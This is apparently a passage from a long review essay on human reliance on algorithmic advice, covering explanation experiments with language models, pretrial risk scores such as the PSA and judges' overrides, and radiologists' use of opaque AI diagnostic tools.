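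People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents per correct maze than when they earned one cent. The apartment participants had received a flat fee, which may have given them little reason to check the model. In another version of the maze task, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But a system that can detect when its path crosses a wall need not recommend that exit, so the result mostly confirms that people reject advice they know to be wrong.

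### Whether an explanation lets someone verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues from such results that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the recommendation is correct. The paper compares this to computing problems whose solutions take very long to find but little time to check. An accurate account of the model's reasoning may not make such a check possible, but a passage from a trusted document that answers the question can, even if it reveals nothing about how the model works.

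Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. It did in five, and in all five people and AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation. Such a clean split is suspicious because Fok and Weld decided what counted as verification when the results were already known. Both had also worked on the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

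The condition nevertheless fits most of the experiments described here. The apartment coefficients let people check the model's arithmetic, but not what an apartment was worth. Highlighting words in a beer review saves little effort, since people still have to read the review to know whether the highlights are representative. Nothing on the screen let the counsellors verify a prediction about the next twelve months, and people who never open an explanation cannot use it to check a prediction.

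The maze studies support the condition most directly, but they also show that it has to include the effort of verifying, because a list of moves allows verification in principle and still did not help. The book review results fit less well, because highlighted words seem to have helped people resist wrong advice on book reviews but not on beer reviews. If the AI's mistakes on book reviews really were obvious, people could catch them by reading the review, whatever the explanation was like.

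Many organisations give their staff a score, and scores are particularly hard to verify. In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, Charlotte Barot (2024) argues that people can understand a score if they know its scale and thresholds, but to evaluate it and propose an alternative, they would usually have to repeat the inference that produced it. A benefit official who learns that a claim scored 0.62 because of the claimant's age and address therefore has little to check. A note that the same bank account appears on another claim would be more useful, because the official could look up both claims.

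### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any recommendation, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether these arguments work better than coefficients and highlighted words. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and most also saw its written explanation, in a neutral or persuasive style. The explanations did not improve people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Marusich and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's explanations with those of newer models, and they expect newer models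 to produce similar results.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for displays that gave more detail about an AI's advice. The advice was right in 75 per cent of trials. With one display, people accepted 67.8 per cent of the correct advice and overrode 43.8 per cent of the wrong advice. With another, they accepted 77.4 per cent of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4 per cent of the wrong advice. The displays changed how often people accepted the advice but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

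Links to sources did somewhat better in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). In this experiment, 308 people answered two-choice questions about obscure facts with help from a language model whose answers were wrong half the time.

| Participants who agreed with the model | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
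| When it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement only with right ones. This fits the verification condition, though people opened an available source only about a quarter of the time. When the model was wrong, 37 per cent of those who opened a source gave the right answer, compared with 24 per cent of those who did not, but those who opened one may already have been more careful.

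Some of the wrong explanations also contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. Although a contradiction on the screen is easy to check, people still agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contained one, compared with 83 per cent when it did not.

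*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest exception to the older findings. In its first experiment, 27 people attempted visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when they saw an AI's answer, and was 49 per cent when they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a further experiment, 80 people answered LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5 per cent of the questions right, compared with 72.5 per cent for those who also read its explanations. The people who read explanations accepted more of the correct answers (89 against 63 per cent) and corrected more of the wrong ones (48 against 28 per cent).

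The expert-written arguments that Cohen and colleagues reused from Bansal and colleagues' study produced only 55.5 per cent. The earlier result on logic questions therefore does not apply to every explanation. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check a good written argument against the question step by step. Matching a paragraph to the shapes in a visual puzzle is harder. Fok and Weld had classed the expert arguments as not allowing verification. If ChatGPT-5's arguments did allow it, verification depends on how well the explanation is written as well as on the task.

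Each LSAT group had only 20 people, so this result needs to be replicated. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers. One of these is probably a copying error, although the percentages are consistent with each other.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which written explanations will help. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and inserted errors into some of it. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but with these they were worse at finding errors than with plain step-by-step reasoning, and they more often mistook correct reasoning for wrong. An organisation that asks its staff which explanations they like could therefore end up with ones that make errors harder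 to find. But plain steps don't help if there are too many. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that long reasoning was repetitive and hard to follow. The eight coefficients shown to the apartment buyers may have been hard to follow too.

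## American bail judges and published risk scores

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant must stay in jail until the case ends or can go home, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a score that estimates the risk of release. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed a prominent example, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Judges may use the same formula for years, whereas people in the apartment experiment used an unfamiliar model for a few minutes. Some scores used at sentencing are proprietary, but anyone can look up the PSA's factors and points. If a decision made with the PSA is hard to understand, the formula is unlikely to be the cause.

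### One defendant's score

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which helps courts introduce the tool, lists its nine factors in *How the PSA Works*: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, and six facts about past convictions, sentences and missed court dates. Each factor adds points to one or more of three totals, which estimate the risk that the defendant will miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence. A conversion table turns the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6 and shows whether the third results in a "violence flag".

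In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor crime) and one missed court date in the past two years.

| | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | not used | 2 | not used |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
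| One recent missed court date | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Reported result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no flag |

This defendant can find out exactly why he scored 5 for a new arrest. The pending charge contributed most, and he would have scored 4 if he had been a year older. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) obliges courts to show all nine factors and all three results in every report. Staff must use software for the official calculation to avoid arithmetic mistakes.

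Suppose he missed the court date because he was in hospital. Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), the missed date still counts, because staff may use only official records and nothing that defendants report about themselves. But someone can tell the judge about the hospital stay. Without the missed date, his scores would have been 3 and 4 instead of 4 and 5, so a judge who believes the explanation has good reason to treat him as a lower risk than his scores indicate.

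Each court system writes its own table, called a release conditions matrix, to match scores with conditions such as regular check-ins. Two counties can therefore recommend different conditions for the same scores. The judge then weighs the recommendation along with other information and can decide otherwise.

### Kentucky judges and their recommendations

Kentucky has used pretrial scores since 1976, according to *Who decides*, a 2025 article from the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. In 2011 a new law required the state's judges to consider the score when setting bail. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes faded as judges returned to their old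 habits. Missed court dates and new arrests increased along with the additional releases.

Kentucky's judges could already see risk scores before they began to receive explicit recommendations. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright used this to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction, comparing cases with and without recommendations. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.

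Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for certain decisions. The public may blame a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime, but a judge who followed an official recommendation to release can at least point to it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes a possible opposing pressure, because scores can misrepresent risk in ways that damage their own legitimacy and that of the judges who use them. Two case files could therefore show the same score and decision even though one judge followed the recommendation because she thought the defendant was safe and the other because it would give her some protection from blame if he was not.

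In another version of the paper, Albright also reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Albright attributes this to some judges following the recommendations more than others, which can produce a racial gap even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants with the same low score, and both grant lenient bail to half of them. The first judge sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the second sees 20 white and 80 Black defendants. Once both judges receive a lenient recommendation for these defendants, the first grants lenient bail to 90 per cent, while the second changes nothing. Across both courtrooms, lenient bail rises from 50 to 82 per cent for white defendants but only to 58 per cent for Black defendants.

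Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for different trends across regions. The two findings may be compatible, because adjusting for regional trends could remove a gap caused by differences between judges in different places. The studies also measured different outcomes, since a defendant who receives harsher bail may still pay it and go home. Either way, a Black defendant who receives harsher bail than a white defendant with the same score cannot tell from the formula whether the difference came from his race, his county or his judge.

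### Judging overrides when some outcomes are missing

None of this shows whether judges are right to override the algorithm. If a judge releases someone against its recommendation, court records show whether that person returned to court or was arrested again, but if a judge jails someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. The records therefore don't reveal when judges mistakenly jail harmless people, and a simple comparison of outcomes among released defendants can be misleading.

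Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. Their 2023 working paper gives the details, and the journal version reports the same main result. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city used its own points formula. Like the PSA, it scored missed court dates and new arrests separately, each from 1 to 6. It recommended detention for the 16 per cent of cases with the highest score for new arrests, and release for the rest, often with regular check-ins. Judges could override a recommendation for any reason, and they overrode 12 per cent of the release recommendations and 54 per cent of the detention recommendations.

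A judge may override because she wants to release more or fewer people overall, or because she disagrees with the algorithm about who is risky. Only the second tests her ability to predict. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. For judge *j*, the effect of discretion is

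Δ*M*ⱼ = *M*ⱼ − *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎

where *M*ⱼ is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, and *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎ is the rate the algorithm would have had while releasing the same share. Misconduct means missing a court date or a new arrest before the case ends. A positive result means that the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking made matters worse.

Court records give *M*ⱼ directly but not *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎, because the judge jailed some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. Judges' rotating shifts help researchers estimate it, because they make it close to random which judge hears the case among defendants arrested at the same time and place. Low-scoring defendants should therefore be about equally risky, on average, whichever judge they see. If a judge released all of them, researchers could observe their average risk. If no judge does, researchers can measure how misconduct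 changes from stricter to more lenient judges and extrapolate to a release rate of 100 per cent.

Suppose three judges release 80, 90 and 95 per cent of the defendants below a certain score, and 12, 13 and 13.5 per cent of those they release commit misconduct. The misconduct rate rises by one point for every ten additional points of release, so a straight line through the three results reaches 14 per cent at full release. That is the estimated misconduct rate for an algorithm that releases everybody below that score. With the real data, the line gave 13.8 per cent for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7 per cent for all defendants. Angelova and colleagues repeated the calculation at a series of cut-off scores and joined the results to get a comparison for every judge's release rate.

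The weak point is the extension of the line, since nobody observes outcomes for the last few defendants. But many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the extension was usually short. The researchers' main result hardly changed when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and then assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants.

### How the judges compared with the score

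About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. That estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true figure could be below half.

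The comparison with chance rests on the gap between two misconduct rates, 15.9 per cent among the defendants judges released and an estimated 14.7 per cent among all defendants. Taken literally, this means judges were jailing people who were safer, on average, than those they released. The second figure has a standard error of one point, so the gap could be partly an accident of estimation. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is better supported.

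Even when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, to allow for judges who might accept more missed court dates in order to prevent violence, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The less accurate judges did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, because the more accurate judges tended to be the fairer ones. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same misconduct risk. A more complex machine learning model that the researchers built from the same inputs reduced misconduct by only a further 0.4 percentage points, so the city gave up little accuracy by using a formula that people could read.

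A randomised trial of the PSA itself, in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. Clerks calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only when the case number was even. In 1,891 cases, receiving the PSA made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. Later analysis found that the PSA did not make the choice between cash bail and release on a signature more accurate, and that following its recommendations automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge.

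The trial dealt with the missing outcomes differently. Nobody knows what share of defendants would have committed misconduct if everyone had gone free without cash bail. But because the trial assigned PSAs by case number, that share should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. This method can compare judges with and without the PSA, but it gives only a range for the PSA acting alone, because the PSA might have released people whom judges in both groups held.

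The results from the two places may conflict less than they seem. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. The Dane County analysis used the recommendations as they stood, so a local matrix that called for cash bail too readily would make the PSA look worse even if the PSA ranked defendants well. The tools, judges and decisions also differed. Neither set of results is enough to conclude that algorithms in general beat judges, or the reverse.

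### What the better judges did differently

The 10 per cent of judges who did better than the algorithm are the best evidence in favour of overrides. Because estimates for individual judges were noisy, Angelova and colleagues called judges low-skill if there was at least a 90 per cent chance that they did worse than the algorithm, and called the rest high-skill. As a group, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates among released defendants 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill judges' rates were 3.5 points above.

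The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for people with similar scores and criminal records. A supervisor therefore could not have identified the less skilled judges from override rates alone. The groups also had similar amounts of experience and similar politics. Police work was the only background characteristic that clearly predicted skill, with former police officers 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

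The groups differed in how they used information outside the formula. In this city, judges received a report that included the risk scores, the charges, the defendant's address and any warnings from pretrial staff. Low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was very informative about risk. They were more likely to release people with warnings on the report, such as a threat to a victim, although these warnings predicted misconduct.

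Low-skill judges also set cash bail more often, by 10 percentage points among defendants with the same score. To use cash bail well, a judge has to guess what a defendant can afford, and the report gave no financial information. High-skill judges more often ordered drug or alcohol treatment, supervision, or no contact with a victim. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources, and less to race. These answers fit the court records, so the judges' stated reasons were somewhat useful, at least as a description of their general habits.

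Some influences on judges' decisions had nothing to do with the defendant. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges decided after hearing the case of someone accused of a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the judge's next four shifts, release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points. They fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and did not clearly change for white defendants. Low-skill judges accounted for the drop, while high-skill judges showed no detectable reaction. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

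If the shoplifting defendant appeared in that courtroom just after this happened, he could check every point in his score and find no mistake. But if the judge jailed him because of a stranger's crime two days earlier, his report would not show that reason, and the judge might not be aware of it either.

### A readable formula and unpredictable judges

The same data give a rough measure of how much judgement opacity remained once the formula was known. For both groups of judges, the scores and all the facts behind them explained only about a fifth of the variation in release decisions. The published information therefore explained little about why some people stayed in jail while others with similar records went home. An outsider who always guessed "released" would still usually be right, because 83 per cent of defendants went free.

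Angelova and colleagues could learn more about the judges' decisions than a defendant or a journalist could, because they had the reports that judges read. Judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and in which they typically asked no questions. The researchers therefore had most of the judges' information. They used it to train a model that imitated the judges' decisions, and then estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the judges had always followed their usual patterns.

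For low-skill judges, the imitation's misconduct rate was about 1 point above the algorithm's, while the judges' own rate was 3.5 points above it. Most of the harm therefore came from judges departing from their own habits. But the high-skill judges' habits also accounted for almost none of their 1.5-point advantage, and the researchers could not reconstruct from the paperwork what these judges noticed in particular cases. In the notation of Bordt and von Luxburg, the researchers knew *f* completely and most of *z*, but still could not recover *g*, whether the overrides were good or bad.

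This makes it hard to decide how much discretion judges should have. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would prevent many bad overrides but also the good ones, such as releasing someone whose only recent missed court date was due to a day in hospital. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which outside information is useful, telling them how the people they released behaved, and adding the useful information to the algorithm. A court might also want to let only its best judges override the algorithm. Skill persisted, with a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in the first and second halves of their cases. But even with more than three years of records, the estimates were generally too imprecise to identify reliably how well each judge performed.

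## Three radiology departments using unexplained AI results

The bail judges could look up every point in a defendant's score. Radiologists, the doctors who diagnose patients from medical images, often use AI tools that give a result without reasons. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a large American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. The departments' three AI tools were about equally opaque to their users, but only one department regularly used the results.

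The researchers began in January 2019 and spent more than 500 hours over ten months watching radiologists work. They studied 40 radiologists, documented over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The radiologists often explained their thinking aloud because they were training students and junior doctors. These explanations gave the researchers more insight than written reports would have, although the reasons a radiologist gives a student may not be the actual reasons for a diagnosis.

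### What the radiologists saw on screen

All three tools used neural networks, and published tests had found their results similar to radiologists'. In the lung and breast departments, radiologists had to form their own view before clicking to see the AI result. The bone age tool entered its result in the draft report before the radiologist opened the case, but radiologists still made their own estimate before considering it.

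| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CT scan, viewed in thin slices | Mammogram, with four flat and four 3D images | One X-ray of the hand and wrist |
| Hardest part of the task | Finding every suspicious spot | Deciding whether an abnormality is malignant | None that radiologists found very hard |
| AI result | Circles around suspected nodules | Symbols on areas classed as malignant | An age in years and months, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
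| Usual response | Examined each mark and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the marks and dismissed them | Looked at the same images again and rarely changed the estimate |

In every department, the AI result differed from the radiologist's view in most of the cases observed. Lebovitz and colleagues give a proportion only for bone age, where the two roughly agreed about a third of the time. The lung and breast tools sometimes failed to mark an area that worried the radiologist, but more often they marked areas the radiologist had not. Radiologists could not see why the results differed from their own views, and at first became less certain of their diagnoses.

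### Lung radiologists who examined each mark

Lung cancer can appear on a CT scan as a nodule, a small white spot that is easy to confuse with normal tissue. Radiologists scroll through neighbouring slices to tell a nodule from a blood vessel. A vessel continues from slice to slice, while a nodule ends abruptly. The radiologists worried most about missing nodules, some of which lie behind ribs.

When the tool marked a spot the radiologists had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled back and forth, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call these AI interrogation practices, the ways experts relate an AI's claims to their own. The name is slightly misleading, because the radiologists were examining the scan rather than the AI. They never found out why the tool had circled a spot, but they could often work out whether it was a nodule.

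One radiologist, Dr T, examined three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another, Dr F, rejected two marks because they showed normal bone protruding into the picture. Both doctors could have told a colleague why they had accepted or rejected a mark, though neither could have explained the model. Checking the marks took extra time but left the radiologists more certain. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and then phoned the technician, and worked on another case while she waited. In the end she reluctantly wrote her report without the tool.

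The lung radiologists were also reassured when the tool found nothing. One said she felt very comfortable ruling out nodules if neither she nor the tool had found any. That agreement may have made her too confident, because both examined the same scan, and a nodule behind a rib that is hard for a person to see may also be hard for the tool to detect.

### Breast radiologists who dismissed most marks

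Each breast radiologist assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on an average case. Early signs of cancer can be very faint, but the radiologists found it even harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant. They had to weigh its shape, edges and density against older images, symptoms and family history, and these often conflicted.

The AI result gave radiologists one more thing to reconcile. They usually looked briefly at the marked area and dismissed it, often because they had already judged it harmless. Dr C could not see why the tool had marked some specks of calcium and not others that looked identical. Dr K complained that it was "just another step for me to do".

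They also disregarded the tool when it left a worrying area unmarked. Dr I explained that she could not decide against a biopsy just because the software had classified the area as normal. The tool could therefore add to the radiologists' work but not reduce it. Some radiologists did think it helped them find tiny calcium deposits in dense breast tissue, though it also marked many harmless ones.

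The hospital's purchase of the tool is weak evidence that it was useful. In 2003 the US government required insurers to reimburse the use of AI in breast cancer screening, and many imaging centres bought it as a result.

### Bone ages in years and months

Doctors order a bone age assessment when a child's growth or puberty is delayed. The result helps them decide whether to prescribe daily growth hormone injections. A radiologist compares the child's X-ray with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The radiologists at Urbanside considered this straightforward and expected a computer to be good at it.

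The radiologists were then surprised by how precise the tool was. They reported bone age in whole years, but the tool gave results such as "11 years 8 months", and they had no standard image for that age. In one case, Dr D thought a boy's bone age was between 8 and 9, while the tool's estimate was closer to 10. She looked at the same X-ray and textbook again, found nothing new and kept her estimate.

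Dr D and a colleague also argued about whether the tool was using the wrist bones, which would have given them a reason to disagree with it. They had no way to find out. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published material that the algorithm could produce maps of the areas that mattered most to each result, but Urbanside had not implemented this feature. The radiologists experienced this as model opacity, though it was partly organisational because the hospital could have shown them more.

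The paper is somewhat inconsistent about how radiologists adopted the results. It reports that radiologists in the bone age department rarely changed their own view, but its introduction and discussion describe the breast and bone age departments together as either ignoring the AI or accepting it without much reflection. Because the tool filled in the report in advance, a later reader who saw the tool's number could not tell whether the radiologist had agreed after careful thought or simply left it in place.

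Lebovitz and colleagues call what happened in these two departments unengaged "augmentation" and argue that it is close to automation. That is true of radiologists who accept every result, but those who ignore every result are making an ordinary human diagnosis. A computer log would not show the difference, because radiologists in all three departments opened the AI results.

### Why the departments responded differently

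Time pressure explains some of the difference. A breast radiologist who spent another 30 seconds on the marks for each of 100 patients would need 50 more minutes a day. But the lung radiologists were also under time pressure, and they still took the time. A bone age radiologist had only seven or eight bone age cases a day, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses, and still did not examine the AI results in as much depth as the lung radiologists did.

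The kind of uncertainty seems to matter more. Lung radiologists were most afraid of overlooking a nodule, and a circle on the scan helped them avoid that. They had fairly explicit criteria for judging the nodules they found, such as whether a nodule was larger than five millimetres or had grown since an earlier scan. Breast radiologists had more trouble judging abnormalities than finding them, and a symbol on the image gave them no new evidence about whether the tissue was malignant. Bone age radiologists had little uncertainty until the tool disagreed with them.

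The departments also valued their tools differently. A senior lung radiologist who had previously worked without one called it "mission-critical", while breast radiologists said that after years of false alarms they had learned not to spend time on the marks. These opinions may have caused the radiologists' behaviour or resulted from it. A radiologist who examines every mark will sometimes find a nodule she had missed, which gives her a reason to continue, while one who dismisses the marks will rarely discover that a mark was right. The breast tool may also have given more false alarms, but the study did not measure this.

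Another explanation is that some AI results are easier to check than others. Lebovitz and colleagues note that a CT scan gives radiologists much more to explore than a single X-ray. This fits Fok and Weld's view that information improves a decision when it lets a person verify the answer. A circle on a CT scan shows the radiologist where to look, and the neighbouring slices often show whether the spot is a nodule. Scrolling through a mammogram may not settle whether an abnormality is cancer, and an age estimate of 11 years and 8 months does not identify which part of the X-ray to check.

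Seniority and general attitudes to technology are less likely explanations, because senior and junior radiologists used the tools similarly and all three departments welcomed new technology. The study cannot separate the other explanations, because the departments differed in task, images, workload and tool. All three also belonged to one well-resourced hospital. A better test would give the same radiologists more time, or easier ways to check the marks, while keeping the task and tool the same.

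### Whether the AI results made diagnoses more accurate

Nobody followed the patients' health over time, so the study cannot show which department's practice was most accurate. When lung radiologists added nodules to a diagnosis, they may have caught cancers early or sent healthy people for unnecessary tests. The breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss most marks. In one case, a radiologist asked for more images because of an area the tool had not marked, and a week later a colleague judged the area benign. The tool may have been right, but there are no later records to confirm it.

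The evidence about accuracy is better for bone age. *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs* (Ridley, 2021) describes a randomised trial with 93 radiologists at six American centres. With AI, their average difference from an expert panel fell from 5.95 to 5.36 months, and the share of cases more than a year off fell from 13 to 9.3 per cent. The median reading time fell from 142 to 102 seconds, whereas Lebovitz and colleagues found that AI tools took extra time in all three departments.

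At one centre in the trial, radiologists were less accurate with AI than without it. They changed accurate AI results for the worse more often than radiologists elsewhere, although they were also the most accurate group. In an accompanying editorial, the radiologist David Rubin wrote that the overall gain was probably too small to matter to patients. If Urbanside's tool was similar, its radiologists probably lost little accuracy by keeping their own estimates.

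### How radiologists combined AI predictions with their own

Lebovitz and colleagues could not measure accuracy, but Agarwal and colleagues did in the experiment mentioned earlier, which found that radiologists underweight AI predictions. In it, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each condition, with no reasons. The researchers defined accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

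The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their assessments towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their assessments about 4 per cent closer to the panel's. Radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they did not combine it well with the AI's predictions.

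Agarwal and colleagues described how radiologists combined them with this equation:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if the patient did not. Someone who combined the information correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1, and would count only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own. The equation fitted their behaviour best on the assumption that they ignored any overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

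An invented case shows how these mistakes interact. A condition affects 10 per cent of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 40 per cent, and then the AI predicts 30 per cent. Compared with the usual 10 per cent, this looks like evidence of disease that multiplies the odds by about 3.9. If she gave it full weight as independent evidence, she would raise her estimate to 72 per cent, but with the weights from the experiment, she raises it to 50 per cent.

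But the AI's prediction already takes the same shadow into account. If it usually predicts 60 per cent for X-rays with such a shadow, then 30 per cent is reassuring and she should have gone below 40. She gave the AI too little weight, yet she also moved her estimate too far and in the wrong direction. Telling her to trust the AI more would make this error worse.

The researchers also calculated who should decide each case, using airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, as their main example. If missing a case cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost all cases alone. If it cost far more, radiologists should take part in about half, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist and the AI together.

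These results do not show that the lung department's approach fails. The participants saw a probability for each condition, which gave them much less to check than a circle on a CT scan does. The AI model also dates from 2019, and a more accurate one would change which cases a hospital should give to people.

### The argument for transparent models

Researchers have proposed two opposite remedies for these problems. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu argue in *Critical Engagement* (2026, first published online in December 2025) that clinicians should be able to see why a model made its recommendation. They count a model as transparent if a clinician can, in practice, learn everything about its process that is relevant to her decision. This includes simple models that people can read directly and complex models paired with a second model that accurately explains them.

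Lim and colleagues give the example of a doctor who plans one treatment when the AI recommends another. She learns that the patient's ethnicity influenced the recommendation, investigates and finds a genetic risk she had overlooked. If the model had been opaque, she would have had to choose between keeping to her own plan, although the AI is usually more accurate, and deferring to the AI without knowing what was wrong with her reasoning. Lim and colleagues think that by deferring she would lose some integrity, and that the decision would be harder to account for.

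The first half of the dilemma is correct on average. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses and a doctor in 85, and they disagree on 15. The AI must then be right in 10 of those 15 and the doctor in 5. But the doctor may be able to tell in which 5 she is right, for example because she knows the patient's history or because the AI is uncertain. She can therefore have good reason to override a more accurate model, even if it is opaque.

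Lim and colleagues consider the objection that a faithful explanation may make no sense to a clinician. For example, a model might recommend palliative care rather than chemotherapy partly because the patient plays badminton. They reply that badminton may stand for an active lifestyle, and that the doctor could use it to start a conversation about what the patient wants. This reply is weak because the doctor would have to guess at the connection and could be wrong. They are more convincing when they warn against having a language model write plausible justifications for whatever another model recommends. They compare this to hiring a skilled speaker to defend all of a doctor's decisions, including the bad ones.

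Lim and colleagues also discuss a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which explanations did not improve clinicians' decisions, and conclude that clinicians need better-designed explanations and more training. These may help, but the breast radiologists at Urbanside would have had to read any explanation within the three minutes they had. Lim and colleagues accept that critical engagement takes time and may be too slow for emergencies. They regard transparency as one advantage to weigh against others, such as accuracy.

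The lung radiologists engaged critically with an opaque tool, so transparency is not always necessary. Clinicians could also learn which patients a tool suits without learning how it works. In *Beyond chronological age*, for example, a commercial bone age tool agreed with radiologists most closely when the child had an orthopaedic problem. Knowing this would help a radiologist decide how seriously to take a disagreement with the tool.

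### The proposal to separate the roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher who also worked on the experiment with Agarwal, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, think radiologists and AI should usually do different work. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes three arrangements from their July 2025 editorial:

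- The AI goes first, for example by preparing a summary of the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- The hospital divides the cases, giving some to the AI alone, some to a radiologist alone and the rest to both.

Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that the most promising approach was to divide the cases between AI and radiologists. An AI could clear normal scans and pass only the abnormal ones to a radiologist. This would avoid the mistakes people make when they combine an AI's prediction with their own, at least in cases handled by only the AI or only the radiologist. It would also save time, unlike a tool that requires a second look at every scan.

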